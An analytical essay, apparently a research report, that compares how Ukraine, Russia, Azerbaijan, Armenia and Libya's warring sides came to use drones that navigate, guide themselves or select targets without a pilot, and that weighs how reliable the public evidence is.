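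The American company Shield AI sent its V-BAT reconnaissance drones to Ukraine for testing in early summer 2024. The drones dealt with jamming through frequency hopping, changes of spectrum and more powerful links rather than full autonomy. CSIS reports that the V-BAT later passed a test against seven powerful jammers. By then it also carried software for navigating without satellites, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the better radio.

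Both armies fly relay drones that pass signals on to other drones, which brings the transmitter closer and helps when hills or buildings get in the way. In the example, a relay 2 kilometres from the truck, as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, would reduce the bubble to about 61 metres. Ukraine has also put Starlink satellite terminals on some of its heavy drones, so their range depends on their batteries rather than the radio horizon. These solutions add equipment that may be too heavy or expensive for a small drone that flies only once.

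Satellite-guided weapons can carry antennas that detect the direction of jamming and filter it out. Russia has fitted its Shaheds with increasingly capable ones, going from four elements to sixteen. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russia's guided bombs became much more accurate that year despite Ukrainian jamming, which researchers attribute to modernised satellite equipment. The bombs became harder to jam without having to recognise or choose a target.

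The case for autonomy is stronger at longer distances. A Chinese company now sells reels of optical fibre up to 100 kilometres long in Russia (Safronov 2026, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*), but that is half the range of the longest-range middle-strike drones. A radio link over such distances needs relays or satellites. Autonomy software adds little weight, and its cost doesn't rise with distance.

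### Weakness or the enemy's jammers

The jamming formula doesn't include army size, so a pilot from a large army loses the link as easily as one from a small army if the jammer and the distances are the same. In Ukraine, though, the weaker army also faces exceptionally strong jamming. RUSI, quoted by Unmanned Airspace, judges that Russia has "the most formidable" counter-drone defences on earth, including jammers at all levels of its ground forces. Much of Ukraine's need for onboard autonomy therefore comes from Russia's jammers, although it could look like a result of Ukraine's weakness.

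Russia faces jamming too and has responded similarly. ISW, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that Russia and Ukraine have both increasingly worked on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023. Some of the pressure toward autonomy comes from an army's own jammers. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that friendly jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones, and IISS reports that the two armies often use overlapping frequencies.

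Skydio designed its older X2 drone for enemies who weren't expected to jam. The drone was built to American military requirements from the early 2010s, with places like Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, and it used fixed frequencies. Russian jamming caused it serious trouble in Ukraine. Skydio's teams then visited the country more than 30 times, and the company's next model could resist jamming and navigate without satellites. The United States was already rich and powerful, but it had bought drones for wars with little or no jamming.

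Weakness may still influence how an army responds to jamming. A poorer army might have to rely on a $100 guidance module where Russia can afford to experiment with cable, but poverty hasn't forced Ukraine to choose software, since it has also bought cable in large numbers. Ukraine's shortage of pilots is a better reason to want terminal guidance. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Such short training would help even if the enemy had no jammers.

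## Ukraine and Russia: which side fielded autonomy first

Ukraine and Russia jam each other's drones so heavily that both have good reason to let software do more of the flying. If weakness speeds adoption, Ukraine should still have gone first or gone further. Ukraine did carry out the earliest reported killing by drones that chose their own targets, but that was a single test, and Russia seems to have been the first to use such weapons regularly. No one can say with confidence when either side took a lead in terminal guidance, if one did.

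Most public information about Russia's autonomous drones comes from Ukrainian officials and analysts, who have good reason to publicise what they find in wreckage. Much of the information about Ukraine's drones comes from the companies that sell them, and the Ukrainian government has less reason to publicise its own experiments. A comparison based on public reports may therefore make Russia look further ahead than it is.

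### Steering the last few hundred metres

Russian engineers took an interest in onboard guidance early in the war. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, gives examples. In 2022 Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, described cameras for drones, real-time image processing and navigation without GPS. His name later appeared on patents for recognising military vehicles automatically. In 2023 a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatross told the defence ministry about talks with a team of AI developers over a guidance system for FPV drones. This fits ISW's finding that both countries were increasingly working on machine vision by mid-2023.

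These dates are for research and negotiations, which can come long before a weapon reaches the front. Russia has used the Lancet in Ukraine since 2022, and the drone's computer modules help with targeting, but it is unclear how much they helped in the first months. If the software could already keep the drone on target during the final dive, Russia had terminal guidance in combat before Ukraine ordered AI-enhanced drones in bulk in 2024. If operators steered the early Lancets all the way by video, the two sides probably fielded terminal guidance at about the same time.

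The two countries also put the technology into different products. Russia's Lancet is a complete loitering munition from an established arms manufacturer. In Ukraine, small companies mostly sell guidance modules for FPV drones, or FPV drones with a module already fitted. The Fourth Law is one of the best known of these companies. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use its Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone whose computer takes over for the last 500 metres.

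In a test that NPR watched outside Kyiv, a pilot locked a drone on to a moving car and let go of the control stick. If a drone steers itself for the last 500 metres of a 10-kilometre flight, the pilot still flies 95 per cent of the way. At 100 kilometres an hour, those 500 metres take 18 seconds.

The head of the company's test team says that people always select the target. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says more broadly that the software can help a drone navigate, choose a target or fly toward one without a human. The company and the army use the Lupynis in a way that requires a pilot's decision, but the software may be able to work without one.

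### Finding the way without satellites

Russia had a clear head start in navigation without satellites, though not in cheap drones. Its Kh-101 cruise missile, fired at Ukraine since 2022, can navigate by camera, as American Tomahawks could in the 1980s. According to Molfar, the Kh-101's onboard control system uses a 1980s type of Intel processor and weighs about 20 kilograms, far too heavy for a small drone.

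A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work. Molfar Intelligence Institute reports that Russia's Susanin navigation module relies on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer, or a Chinese equivalent. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, puts the price of such a computer at about $100. Russia has put the module into the cheap Molniya attack drone and into the Geran-4 and Geran-5, part of the drone family it developed from Iran's Shahed.

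Ukraine's long-range drones already relied heavily on visual navigation when CSIS published its study in early 2025. Ukraine may therefore have been ahead of Russia in fitting it to inexpensive drones. However, the equipment may have first flown months before anyone described it, so the dates of these descriptions don't establish how long a Ukrainian lead lasted, or even that there was one.

### How many drones still need a pilot

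The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 equaled about 0.5% of that year's drone production. The industry has since grown a lot and guidance modules have become much cheaper, so this percentage is a poor guide to the share in 2026.

According to a March 2026 report by the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, Ukrainian companies made $6.3 billion worth of aerial drones in 2025. The report gives the growth in value over the previous year as 137 per cent in one place and 127 per cent in another, so output in 2024 was worth between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion. Production of FPV drones grew by 110 per cent and that of long-range strike drones by 169 per cent. At least 150 companies were active in the industry. Total output is probably higher than the reported figure, because some brigades build their own drones and volunteers buy many others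 outside the official system.

These figures don't separate drones with onboard autonomy from the rest. KSE Institute describes a shift toward automatic target recognition and early swarms, but says AI is "still mainly human-in-the-loop", meaning a person makes the final decision to strike.

NPR's "dozens" of units barely narrows down the total either. If fifty units each used 1,000 Lupynis drones a month, they would use 600,000 a year, or 15 per cent of the four million drones that Scharre says Ukraine makes. If each used 100 a month, the share would be 1.5 per cent. The Fourth Law is also only one of the companies selling such drones.

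The number of drones that people fly by hand is easier to estimate, at least as a rough minimum. Fibre-optic drones, which a pilot can steer until impact, were on course in early 2026 to make up about a quarter of Ukraine's production that year. An unknown share of the rest has no guidance software, and pilots fly most of the drones that do have terminal guidance until the last stretch. So people still do most of the flying of Ukraine's attack drones at the front, although software increasingly handles the last stretch, which jamming makes the hardest part to fly.

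Software may also be taking over more of the search for targets. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of RFE/RL, published a report by Кузаков and Мартищенко on the army's use of AI, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, struck it. Now without an operator"). It opens with a quotation praising AI that detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it, when the person at the controls may not see it at all. CSIS gives the same distance as the average for target recognition in combat. If pilots now often accept targets that the software found, they play a smaller part in the decision than when they had to find targets themselves.

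### The ten drones of 2024

In June 2026, Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. This is the best-known claim that Ukraine has used autonomous weapons. It concerns a swarm that Alexander Kokhanovskyy says Ukrainian forces launched in mid-2024.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises New Scientist's account of a one-off test in which ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died in the test.

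If this is accurate, the quadcopters meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because software chose which people to target within an area that a person had chosen. But the only source for the account is Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in the subject because he makes drones and thinks Ukraine should change its rules against fully autonomous targeting. He is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step.

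The drones had cut their communications link, so somebody must also have learned of the two deaths another way. A reconnaissance drone may have filmed the attack, or Ukrainian soldiers may have intercepted Russian radio messages. Without such a record, it is hard to rule out that something else on a busy front killed the two men.

The instruction to destroy everything makes the test less impressive as technology. A drone needs far better recognition to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or from a farmer, than to attack anything it finds in an area where the army believes only enemies are present. The summary doesn't show whether the software could make these distinctions, and it is unclear how many of the ten drones hit anything. CSIS estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of ordinary hand-flown strikes succeed, so ten pilots might have expected one or two hits.

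An older claim, if true, would make Ukraine's lead longer. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had already carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. This too is a manufacturer's account of its own product. New Scientist described the 2024 test as the first killing, so it apparently doesn't count Saker's attacks as an earlier one. They could still have been the first time a Ukrainian drone selected and struck a target by itself.

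### What Ukraine's approval rule requires

Ukraine requires a person to verify the target before a strike. This rule is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which sets out how American officials should review autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

The 2024 test seems to break the rule. Kokhanovskyy's account would be consistent with it only if the rule came later or somebody authorised an exception, and it is not clear which. Either way, a unit was able to try such drones in combat, which suggests that commanders have to enforce the rule because nothing in the hardware does.

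Ukraine's middle-strike drones raise a similar doubt on a larger scale, because the defence ministry's description of them doesn't mention an operator confirming the target. Once jamming cuts the link to the operator, the drone can only abort the attack or strike without confirmation, which would break the rule.

Some research supports Andrew Hoskins's doubt that human approval is much of a safeguard. Molfar cites a June 2025 study of AI that recommends targets, by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The faster the recommendations come, the less time a person has to check each one, and in the extreme case the operator only presses a button. Molfar also cites research from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, which finds that a cancel button is not enough for control, which depends on things like the operator's training,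 the design of the screen and the time available.

An FPV pilot with terminal guidance is in a better position than that, at least when the pilot finds the truck and decides to attack it. The rule would protect much less if software found the truck, marked it as a target and gave the pilot three seconds to approve the attack. Ukraine could move from the first arrangement to the second without changing its policy.

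### Russia's V2U and Molniya

Judging by its use of these weapons, Russia has made no comparable promise to keep a person involved in the final decision. The V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, appeared in February 2025. Reports of wider use begin in summer 2026 and concern the Molniya, a simple fixed-wing attack drone.

Nearly all of them go back to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio technology specialist known as "Flash", who was an adviser at the defence ministry at the time and now advises the president. On 1 July, Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) relayed his statement that an autonomous Molniya had attacked a Ukrainian site without a pilot. Two days later he said that Russia had begun using this version on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to Костенко's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом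 у Запоріжжі* (2026). In September, Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) cited him as saying that Molniyas use AI to search for targets and hit them.

Lenta.ru is a Russian news site, but it was repeating a Ukrainian official, so its reports are not independent confirmation. It is also unclear what "mass" means in numbers. Beskrestnov is well placed to know, since a radio specialist can detect the absence of a control signal. But that absence doesn't prove that the software chose the target, because a Molniya flying to a stored location would also have no control signal.

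The most specific case comes from *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion piece in the Moscow Times, an independent Russian newspaper. It reports that on 6 July, in Zaporizhzhia, a drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians. The title's claim that this drone was the first can be true only if Kokhanovskyy's story is wrong or a test doesn't count.

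Russia does not rely entirely on software even for the Molniya, since it also flies some of them on fibre-optic cable. It seems to be scaling up the whole family. Kryzhanivska reports that a larger model, the Molniya-13, is becoming a mass-produced weapon and appearing along more of the front, most likely to attack shelters with its bigger warhead.

### The strike on Kyiv

On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs in daylight with 29 jet-powered drones, killing at least nine people and injuring nearly fifty. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) lists damage to four apartment buildings, the National Opera House, the German Embassy and 37 vehicles. Meduza's *Russian drones hit central Kyiv, killing at least 6* (2026), published during the attack, reports that the drone near the embassy struck at around 4 p.m.

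The raid was part of a much larger campaign. Rannou (2026), in *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day*, cited air force figures showing that Russia had launched 77 drones at Ukraine the previous night, including decoys. Of the 77, 52 were jet-powered.

Beskrestnov attributed the scattered damage to Kyiv's jamming. He wrote that the city has two electronic "domes", one against drones that navigate by satellite and one against drones that a pilot steers by radio. Drones that get through have to rely on their own guidance, so they now strike "practically 'at random'", as translated in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

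Russian pilots had recently been able to steer some of these drones. On 21 October, *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) described long-range drones that carried cameras and used mesh networks for precise strikes on Kyiv. In a mesh network, drones can relay signals for one another, which keeps a pilot in contact over a long distance. If Beskrestnov is right about the second dome, Ukraine found a way to disrupt that control within about six weeks, and Russia kept attacking with drones that could operate without it.

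Whether the drones were autonomous weapons depends on what they did after losing contact. The computer could have used the drone's camera to find a building whose position the crew had stored before launch. It could have kept tracking a building that a pilot had marked before the link failed. Or it could have searched the city for something that looked like a target and dived on it. The weapon selected the target only in the last case. NV says that jamming forced the drones to select targets with onboard systems, but the scattered damage also fits the other two cases, since a drone that navigates badly by camera will also hit the wrong building.

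Target selection is even less certain because, according to Beskrestnov, Russia used a different program on 2 December. He said a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel. Скуратов (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, relays his explanation that the alternative program makes the drone strike anywhere. If so, the drones that hit Kyiv may have involved less target selection than usual. A drone that dives on whatever is below it has probably not selected a target in any useful sense, although the results for people on the ground are at least as bad.

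It is also unclear how many of the 29 drones had lost their links. To settle these questions, investigators would probably need working software from a drone that crashed without exploding.

The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, cited by Kryzhanivska, thinks Russia is using Ukrainian cities as a testing range. He counts 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. These drones are more effective at night, so he infers that Russia wanted to adjust its camera guidance and then use videos posted by residents to learn where the drones had landed. Daylight would help an ordinary camera, but daytime strikes also frighten people and disrupt the capital's working day, which would be reason enough for Russia to accept higher drone losses.

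### The dates side by side

The table lists the main events in order. The last column matters as much as the first because few of the claims have independent confirmation.

| Date | Side | Kind of autonomy | First use or scale | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | Russia | Navigation without satellites | Kh-101 cruise missiles match camera images to stored ones | Ukrainian analysts |
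| Mid-2023 | Both | Terminal guidance | Growing work on machine vision | Analysts at ISW |
| October 2023 | Ukraine | Target selection | Saker reports small-scale use of its Scout | Manufacturer |
| 2024 | Ukraine | Mostly navigation and terminal guidance | Government starts buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones | CSIS study |
| Mid-2024 | Ukraine | Target selection | Ten drones reportedly kill two soldiers in one test | One drone maker |
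| Mid-2024 | Russia | Terminal guidance | Lancet in regular use, with a claimed hit rate of 77.7 per cent | Russian claim |
| By early 2025 | Ukraine | Navigation without satellites | Long-range drones rely heavily on it | CSIS interviews |
| February 2025 | Russia | Target selection | V2U reaches the front | Ukrainian intelligence |
| 2025 | Ukraine | Terminal guidance | Large-scale use on short-range drones | Journalist David Axe |
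| 2026 | Ukraine | Terminal guidance, perhaps target selection | Large-scale use on middle-strike drones | Axe and the defence ministry |
| July 2026 | Russia | Target selection | "Mass" use of an autonomous Molniya | Ukrainian adviser |
| By late 2026 | Russia | Navigation without satellites | Susanin module in Geran and Molniya drones | Ukrainian analysts |
| December 2026 | Russia | Onboard guidance, perhaps target selection | Strike on Kyiv | Ukrainian adviser |

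Ukraine used target selection seven or eight months before Russia did if the 2024 test happened as Kokhanovskyy describes it. The lead was about sixteen months if counted from Saker's claim. Someone who accepts neither manufacturer's claim would conclude that Russia was first, in February 2025.

Russia has led in regular use since then. Its lead has lasted 22 months so far if the V2U chooses its own targets, or five months if counted only from the reports of mass use of the Molniya. The lead would almost disappear if Ukraine's middle-strike drones attack without an operator's confirmation, because Ukraine was using them in large numbers in the same year.

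The dates for terminal guidance are too close together and too vague to show which side fielded it first. Russia did have an advantage in satellite-free navigation in 2022, but it came from expensive missiles and had little to do with the war.

### Why the two sides stayed so close

Ukraine's early test fits the desperation hypothesis reasonably well, because an outnumbered army tried a risky weapon that its government still doesn't officially allow. The later record fits much worse. If military disadvantage makes a country drop its limits, Ukraine should have turned that test into a programme, and done so before Russia. Instead, Russia, the stronger side, seems to have moved from trial to regular use while Ukraine kept its restriction.

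Ukraine's weakness might even be a reason to keep the rule. The country depends on foreign governments for money and missiles, and many of them are uneasy about weapons that choose their own targets, so it could lose support by alarming them. Russia has less to lose because most Western goodwill towards it is already gone. Ukrainian companies also hope to sell to NATO countries after the war, and the KSE Institute advises investors to favour products built to NATO standards. This does not prove that outside pressure explains the rule.

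Ukraine's weakness seems to have had a stronger effect on Russia, by pushing it toward autonomy. Beskrestnov points out that Ukraine makes its own jammers but has to import the missiles that work best against Shaheds. With plenty of missiles, Ukraine could shoot down more of the drones and rely less on jamming, which gives Russia a reason to build drones that need no link.

Software talent helped Ukraine. Before the war, Azhnyuk's company sold a million cameras that let people watch their pets remotely. Recognising a pet in an image is similar to recognising a truck, and Azhnyuk brought his experience with cameras and image recognition to The Fourth Law. Foreign companies such as Skydio and foreign governments also helped. Private foreign money probably mattered less. According to the KSE Institute, Ukrainian defence technology companies attracted about $129 million in 2025, including some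 domestic grants. That is about 2 per cent of the $6.8 billion market for drones, ground robots and jammers, although the largest investments went to AI and other software.

Yet Russia reached about the same point with fewer of these advantages. It has done poorly in the wider competition over AI, as Dubow's title indicates, and sanctions limit the chips it can buy. It gets around them with Chinese electronics and smuggled American modules. Azhnyuk compares his own drones' software to "calculators", in contrast to the AI that runs in data centres. A country can build a weapon like this without a leading AI laboratory if it has decent engineers, a cheap computer and pictures of the enemy's vehicles, and both countries did. Capacity therefore explains why both sides could adopt onboard autonomy, but does little to explain which went first.

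Mutual adaptation explains the timing better. Both armies began working on machine vision at about the same time, in response to the same problem. The Lupynis software was trained on hours of combat footage, which Russia can collect just as easily. The contest over Kyiv shows this adaptation most clearly. Russia linked its drones by mesh network, Ukraine jammed the links, and the drones fell back on their own guidance. Russia had been developing that guidance for years, so the six weeks measure only how fast it changed its tactics.

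Ukraine and Russia have different rules about human approval, although they are fighting the same war and both have combat data, suitable software and an urgent reason to use it. A difference in how much each cares about hitting the wrong people (d in the earlier decision rule, the weight a state gives to a weapon's errors) would explain this more simply than a difference in strength. Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that cheap drones in large numbers make up for software that is wrong 25 per cent of the time. At that rate, about seven drones in a raid of 29 would attack the wrong thing. An attacker who gives those errors little weight has little reason to wait for better software.

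Russia may also have a technical reason to use autonomy. Molfar points out that hitting moving targets far behind the front requires either autonomy or a good communications network, such as a satellite constellation like Starlink or a chain of relays. Ukraine can put Starlink terminals on some of its heavy drones. Russia has many more soldiers and aircraft but is at a disadvantage in communications, and a narrow disadvantage like this could push a strong army toward autonomous weapons even when it is winning. This would be a version of the desperation hypothesis in which lacking a particular capability matters much more than being the weaker side overall.

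## Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya: autonomy bought or supplied from abroad

Ukraine and Russia build most of their own attack drones, but Armenia, Azerbaijan and both sides in Libya's civil war had to get nearly all their advanced weapons from abroad. How soon they had onboard autonomy therefore depended on who would sell or give it to them. If need matters most, the side in more danger should still have searched harder for a supplier and adopted first.

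### What Armenia and Azerbaijan could afford

Nagorno-Karabakh is a region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders that long had a mostly Armenian population. Armenian forces won a war over it that ended in 1994 and kept the region along with surrounding Azerbaijani land. Serious fighting broke out again in April 2016. In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan retook much of the territory in a six-week war that killed an estimated 5,700 people, according to a SIPRI comparison of Armenia's and Azerbaijan's spending and arms imports before the war.

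| | Armenia | Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 2020 | $634 million | $2,238 million |
| Military spending as a share of GDP | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Volume of arms imports, 2011–20 (Armenia = 1) | 1 | 8.2 |
| Share of imports from Russia | 94% | 60% |
| Share of imports from Israel | 0% | 27% |

Azerbaijan spent three and a half times as much on its military as Armenia, almost entirely because its economy was larger. Armenia was already spending about twice the world average share of GDP on its military, and would have had to spend about 17 per cent of GDP to match Azerbaijan's budget.

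Russia often sold weapons to Armenia at a discount or gave them as aid, while Azerbaijan usually paid full price, which it could afford. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said in 2016 that the country had spent $5 billion on Israeli military equipment, nearly eight times Armenia's whole military budget for 2020.

Azerbaijan spent some of that money on loitering munitions. Israel first delivered the Harop around 2015, and Azerbaijan also had smaller Israeli types, including the SkyStriker and the Orbiter 1K. Shortly before the 2020 war, it added at least five armed Bayraktar TB2 drones from Turkey.

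### Four years of warning

Azerbaijan reportedly used Harops in the fighting of 2016, so Armenia had four years to respond before the 2020 war. Armenia was poorer than Azerbaijan, in danger, and aware of what the weapon could do. The desperation hypothesis predicts that a country in that position will hurry to get something similar.

Armenia did buy more weapons after 2016. Dovich, writing for the Armenian news outlet CivilNet, reports from SIPRI's data that Azerbaijan imported a little over three times as much as Armenia in 2015–19, a much smaller gap than over the whole decade. 1lurer.am (2021), another Armenian news site, calculates that 62 per cent of Armenia's arms imports for the decade came in 2019.

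Most of the equipment Armenia acquired was conventional. Russia delivered Iskander ballistic missiles in 2016, rocket artillery over the next year and four Su-30SM combat aircraft in 2019. The aircraft don't seem to have taken part in the 2020 war. Jordan sold Armenia second-hand air defence systems. Armenia had shown a small loitering munition of its own, the HRESH, in 2018, but it had nothing comparable to Azerbaijan's stock of Israeli weapons.

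One possible reason is that Armenia didn't feel as exposed as it was. It hosted a Russian base and belonged to a Russian-led alliance. The Human Security Centre, a think tank, suggests that Armenia's government may have expected Russia to protect it. Relying on a stronger country is close to one of the alternatives to adoption that Wyatt considered.

Armenia also had few good sellers to choose from. Russia, its main supplier, had no well-established loitering munition to offer. Israel did, but Azerbaijan bought 17 per cent of Israel's major arms exports in 2016–20, so Israel had a strong commercial reason not to arm Azerbaijan's enemy.

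### Who chose the Harop's targets

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harop from the Harpy, but the Harop is less autonomous. The Harpy homes in on radar signals by itself, while the Harop carries a camera and sends video to an operator.

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, find that most manufacturers describe their loitering munitions as requiring an operator to authorise the strike. Their longer study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, describes the Harop's flight, relying mostly on IAI's description. Before launch, the crew programs the Harop with a holding area, where it flies and circles on its own. An operator then sends it toward a possible target, checks the video, selects what to hit and orders the attack. The Harop tracks that target and dives on it. If a civilian car appears, the operator can call off the dive and try again later with the same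 weapon.

So the navigation and the final tracking are autonomous, but a person chooses the target. Under the Pentagon's directive, a Harop used this way is semi-autonomous, like an FPV drone with terminal guidance.

IAI's brochure, *HAROP* (2025), is more ambiguous. It says the weapon can seek and identify targets in a designated area and plan its own attack route, but it also lists "man-in-the-loop attack" among the selling points. The first description may include the operator's work, or the software may be able to do more now than it could in 2020.

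There is no good public evidence that a Harop chose its own target in the 2020 war. In a 2021 article on drones over Nagorno-Karabakh, which Bode and Watts cite, the Dutch writer Joël Postma describes the Harop as "manually targeted". Azerbaijan's defence ministry published a lot of footage from its drones, which shows that video links often worked but not who or what selected the vehicles as targets. However, an operator with a working link had little reason to leave the choice to software.

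The 2016 fighting may be a better candidate. The Human Security Centre writes that Azerbaijan used both Harpys and Harops that year, and IAI advertises the Harpy as "fully autonomous". If both are right, Azerbaijan, which was the stronger side, used an autonomous weapon eight years before the reported Ukrainian test with ten quadcopters. But SIPRI mentions only Harops, and the two weapons have similar names and a common ancestry, so a mix-up is quite possible.

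### How much the drones decided

Armenia lost far more equipment than Azerbaijan in the 2020 war. Oryx, a group that counts losses visible in photographs and videos, documented more than 200 lost Armenian tanks, several times the number it found for Azerbaijan.

Drones don't account for all of this, since Azerbaijani soldiers captured many of those tanks. Published video also overrepresents drone strikes because drones, unlike artillery shells, film their own attacks. RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* links the attention that Azerbaijan's drones received to this footage, and treats the drones as one part of a broader spread of precise weapons that includes ballistic missiles.

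Some analysts whom SIPRI cites consider Israeli loitering munitions and drones an important part of Azerbaijan's superiority. *Assess Autonomous Weapons* (2024) describes them in a more modest role, preparing the way for tanks, artillery and infantry. These views are compatible. If drones knocked out the guns and air defences that would have stopped an advance, and soldiers then advanced, Azerbaijan needed both, and there is no obvious way to determine how much each contributed.

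Even if drones won the war outright, that would lend little support to the desperation hypothesis, because they won it for the side with more money. Part of the drones' effect would also be due to the TB2, which a crew flies remotely, rather than to onboard autonomy.

*Assess Autonomous Weapons* nevertheless uses Azerbaijan as an example of a small state willing to try "relatively untested technologies" to reach its goals. But Azerbaijan was the larger country in this war. By 2020 it had also owned Harops for about five years and used them in combat, so using them again was not much of a risk.

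### Whether an old defeat counts as weakness

A better reply in support of the desperation hypothesis is that Azerbaijan was trying to reverse a defeat. It had lost the first war, and Armenian forces had occupied its territory for more than twenty years. This fits Posen's finding that defeat opens armed forces to reform. It also fits prospect theory if Azerbaijan's leaders measured their position against the borders they had before the first war.

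This is a reasonable account of why Azerbaijan wanted new weapons, but it doesn't show that Azerbaijan was weak. According to EVN Report, an Armenian magazine, Azerbaijan inherited 436 Soviet tanks to Armenia's 77, and 63 warplanes to Armenia's three. Those figures are far from complete, because people in the region were also arming themselves by smuggling and by robbing Soviet military stores, as Boston University's *Violence Begetting Violence* (2026) describes. Still, Azerbaijan seems to have lost the first war despite having more equipment, and it entered the second with more equipment and much more money.

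If past defeat counts as weakness, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute. Armenia was the weaker side in 2020 and Azerbaijan had lost in 1994, so the result would have fit the hypothesis whichever of them adopted loitering munitions first. Most armies have lost a war at some point, so someone could also call Russia weak because of Afghanistan, or the United States because of Vietnam.

The claim about defeat can be tested if it is treated separately, as a prediction that a country that has lost a war will adopt new weapons sooner than an equally rich country that hasn't. Azerbaijan's record gives this version only weak support. IAI unveiled the Harop in 2009, and Azerbaijan received its first ones about six years later, 21 years after its defeat. Oil had made the country much richer during those 21 years. Azerbaijan wanted revenge throughout but bought the weapons only after it had the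 money, so it is a better example for the capacity hypothesis.

### What Armenia bought after losing

Armenia lost the 2020 war and has been weaker than Azerbaijan since, so under either version of the hypothesis it should be adopting autonomous weapons quickly. Its best-known orders since then have been for conventional weapons, including rocket launchers and air-defence missiles from India, and radars and howitzers from France. Armenian companies have also shown new loitering munitions, but there is little public evidence that Armenia has fielded weapons that choose their own targets.

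These purchases make sense for a country that has just lost much of its artillery and air defences. They also show how much a weak buyer depends on its suppliers. Russia needed its weapons for Ukraine, so Armenia had to look elsewhere. According to SIPRI's *OSCE arms embargo on Nagorno-Karabakh (Azerbaijan)*, some European governments were observing a voluntary embargo that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had requested in 1992, and they began to reconsider it only during the peace process of 2024–25.

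### What the UN Panel wrote about Libya

Libya is a more promising case for the desperation hypothesis, because the side that used the disputed weapon had recently been losing. In April 2019 forces under Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the internationally recognised Government of National Accord. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, reported that Haftar's forces had local air superiority over most of Libya. The Tripoli government had some TB2s from Turkey, but Haftar's air defences, which the United Arab Emirates had supplied, shot them down easily.

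Turkey then intervened, signing a military agreement with the Tripoli government in November 2019. By the end of January 2020, the Panel had identified Turkish frigates, anti-aircraft missiles and anti-aircraft guns in the country. Turkish advisers also arrived. With Haftar's advantage in the air gone, the government's forces went on the offensive on 27 March and had pushed him away from Tripoli by early June.

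The Panel's account of this offensive includes the Kargu-2, an explosive-carrying quadcopter that one soldier can carry, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. The Panel wrote that armed drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and other loitering munitions hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that their programming let them attack "without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

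News outlets reported this as perhaps the first time an autonomous robot had killed a person. If so, it happened about four years before the reported test near Chasiv Yar. But Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, pointed out in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the Panel didn't write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone by itself. The Panel's account of the offensive doesn't give the date, place or victims of any particular Kargu-2 attack. Many later accounts date the attack to March, when the offensive began, but the Panel first identified the weapon in Libya two months later, on 27 May.

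The Panel wrote that "these suffered significant casualties" straight after mentioning Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, so "these" seems to refer to the Pantsirs. Brookings took the phrase to mean that drones had caused significant casualties in a convoy, and the journalist James Vincent, writing for The Verge, also took it to refer to Haftar's forces. If the phrase is about the Pantsirs, it is much weaker evidence of deaths.

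The phrase "without requiring data connectivity" is also unclear. It could describe a drone with terminal guidance, which needs no link after a pilot has marked the target. The word "find" suggests a drone that looks for a target after launch, but the Panel described how the weapons were programmed, not what they did on any particular occasion.

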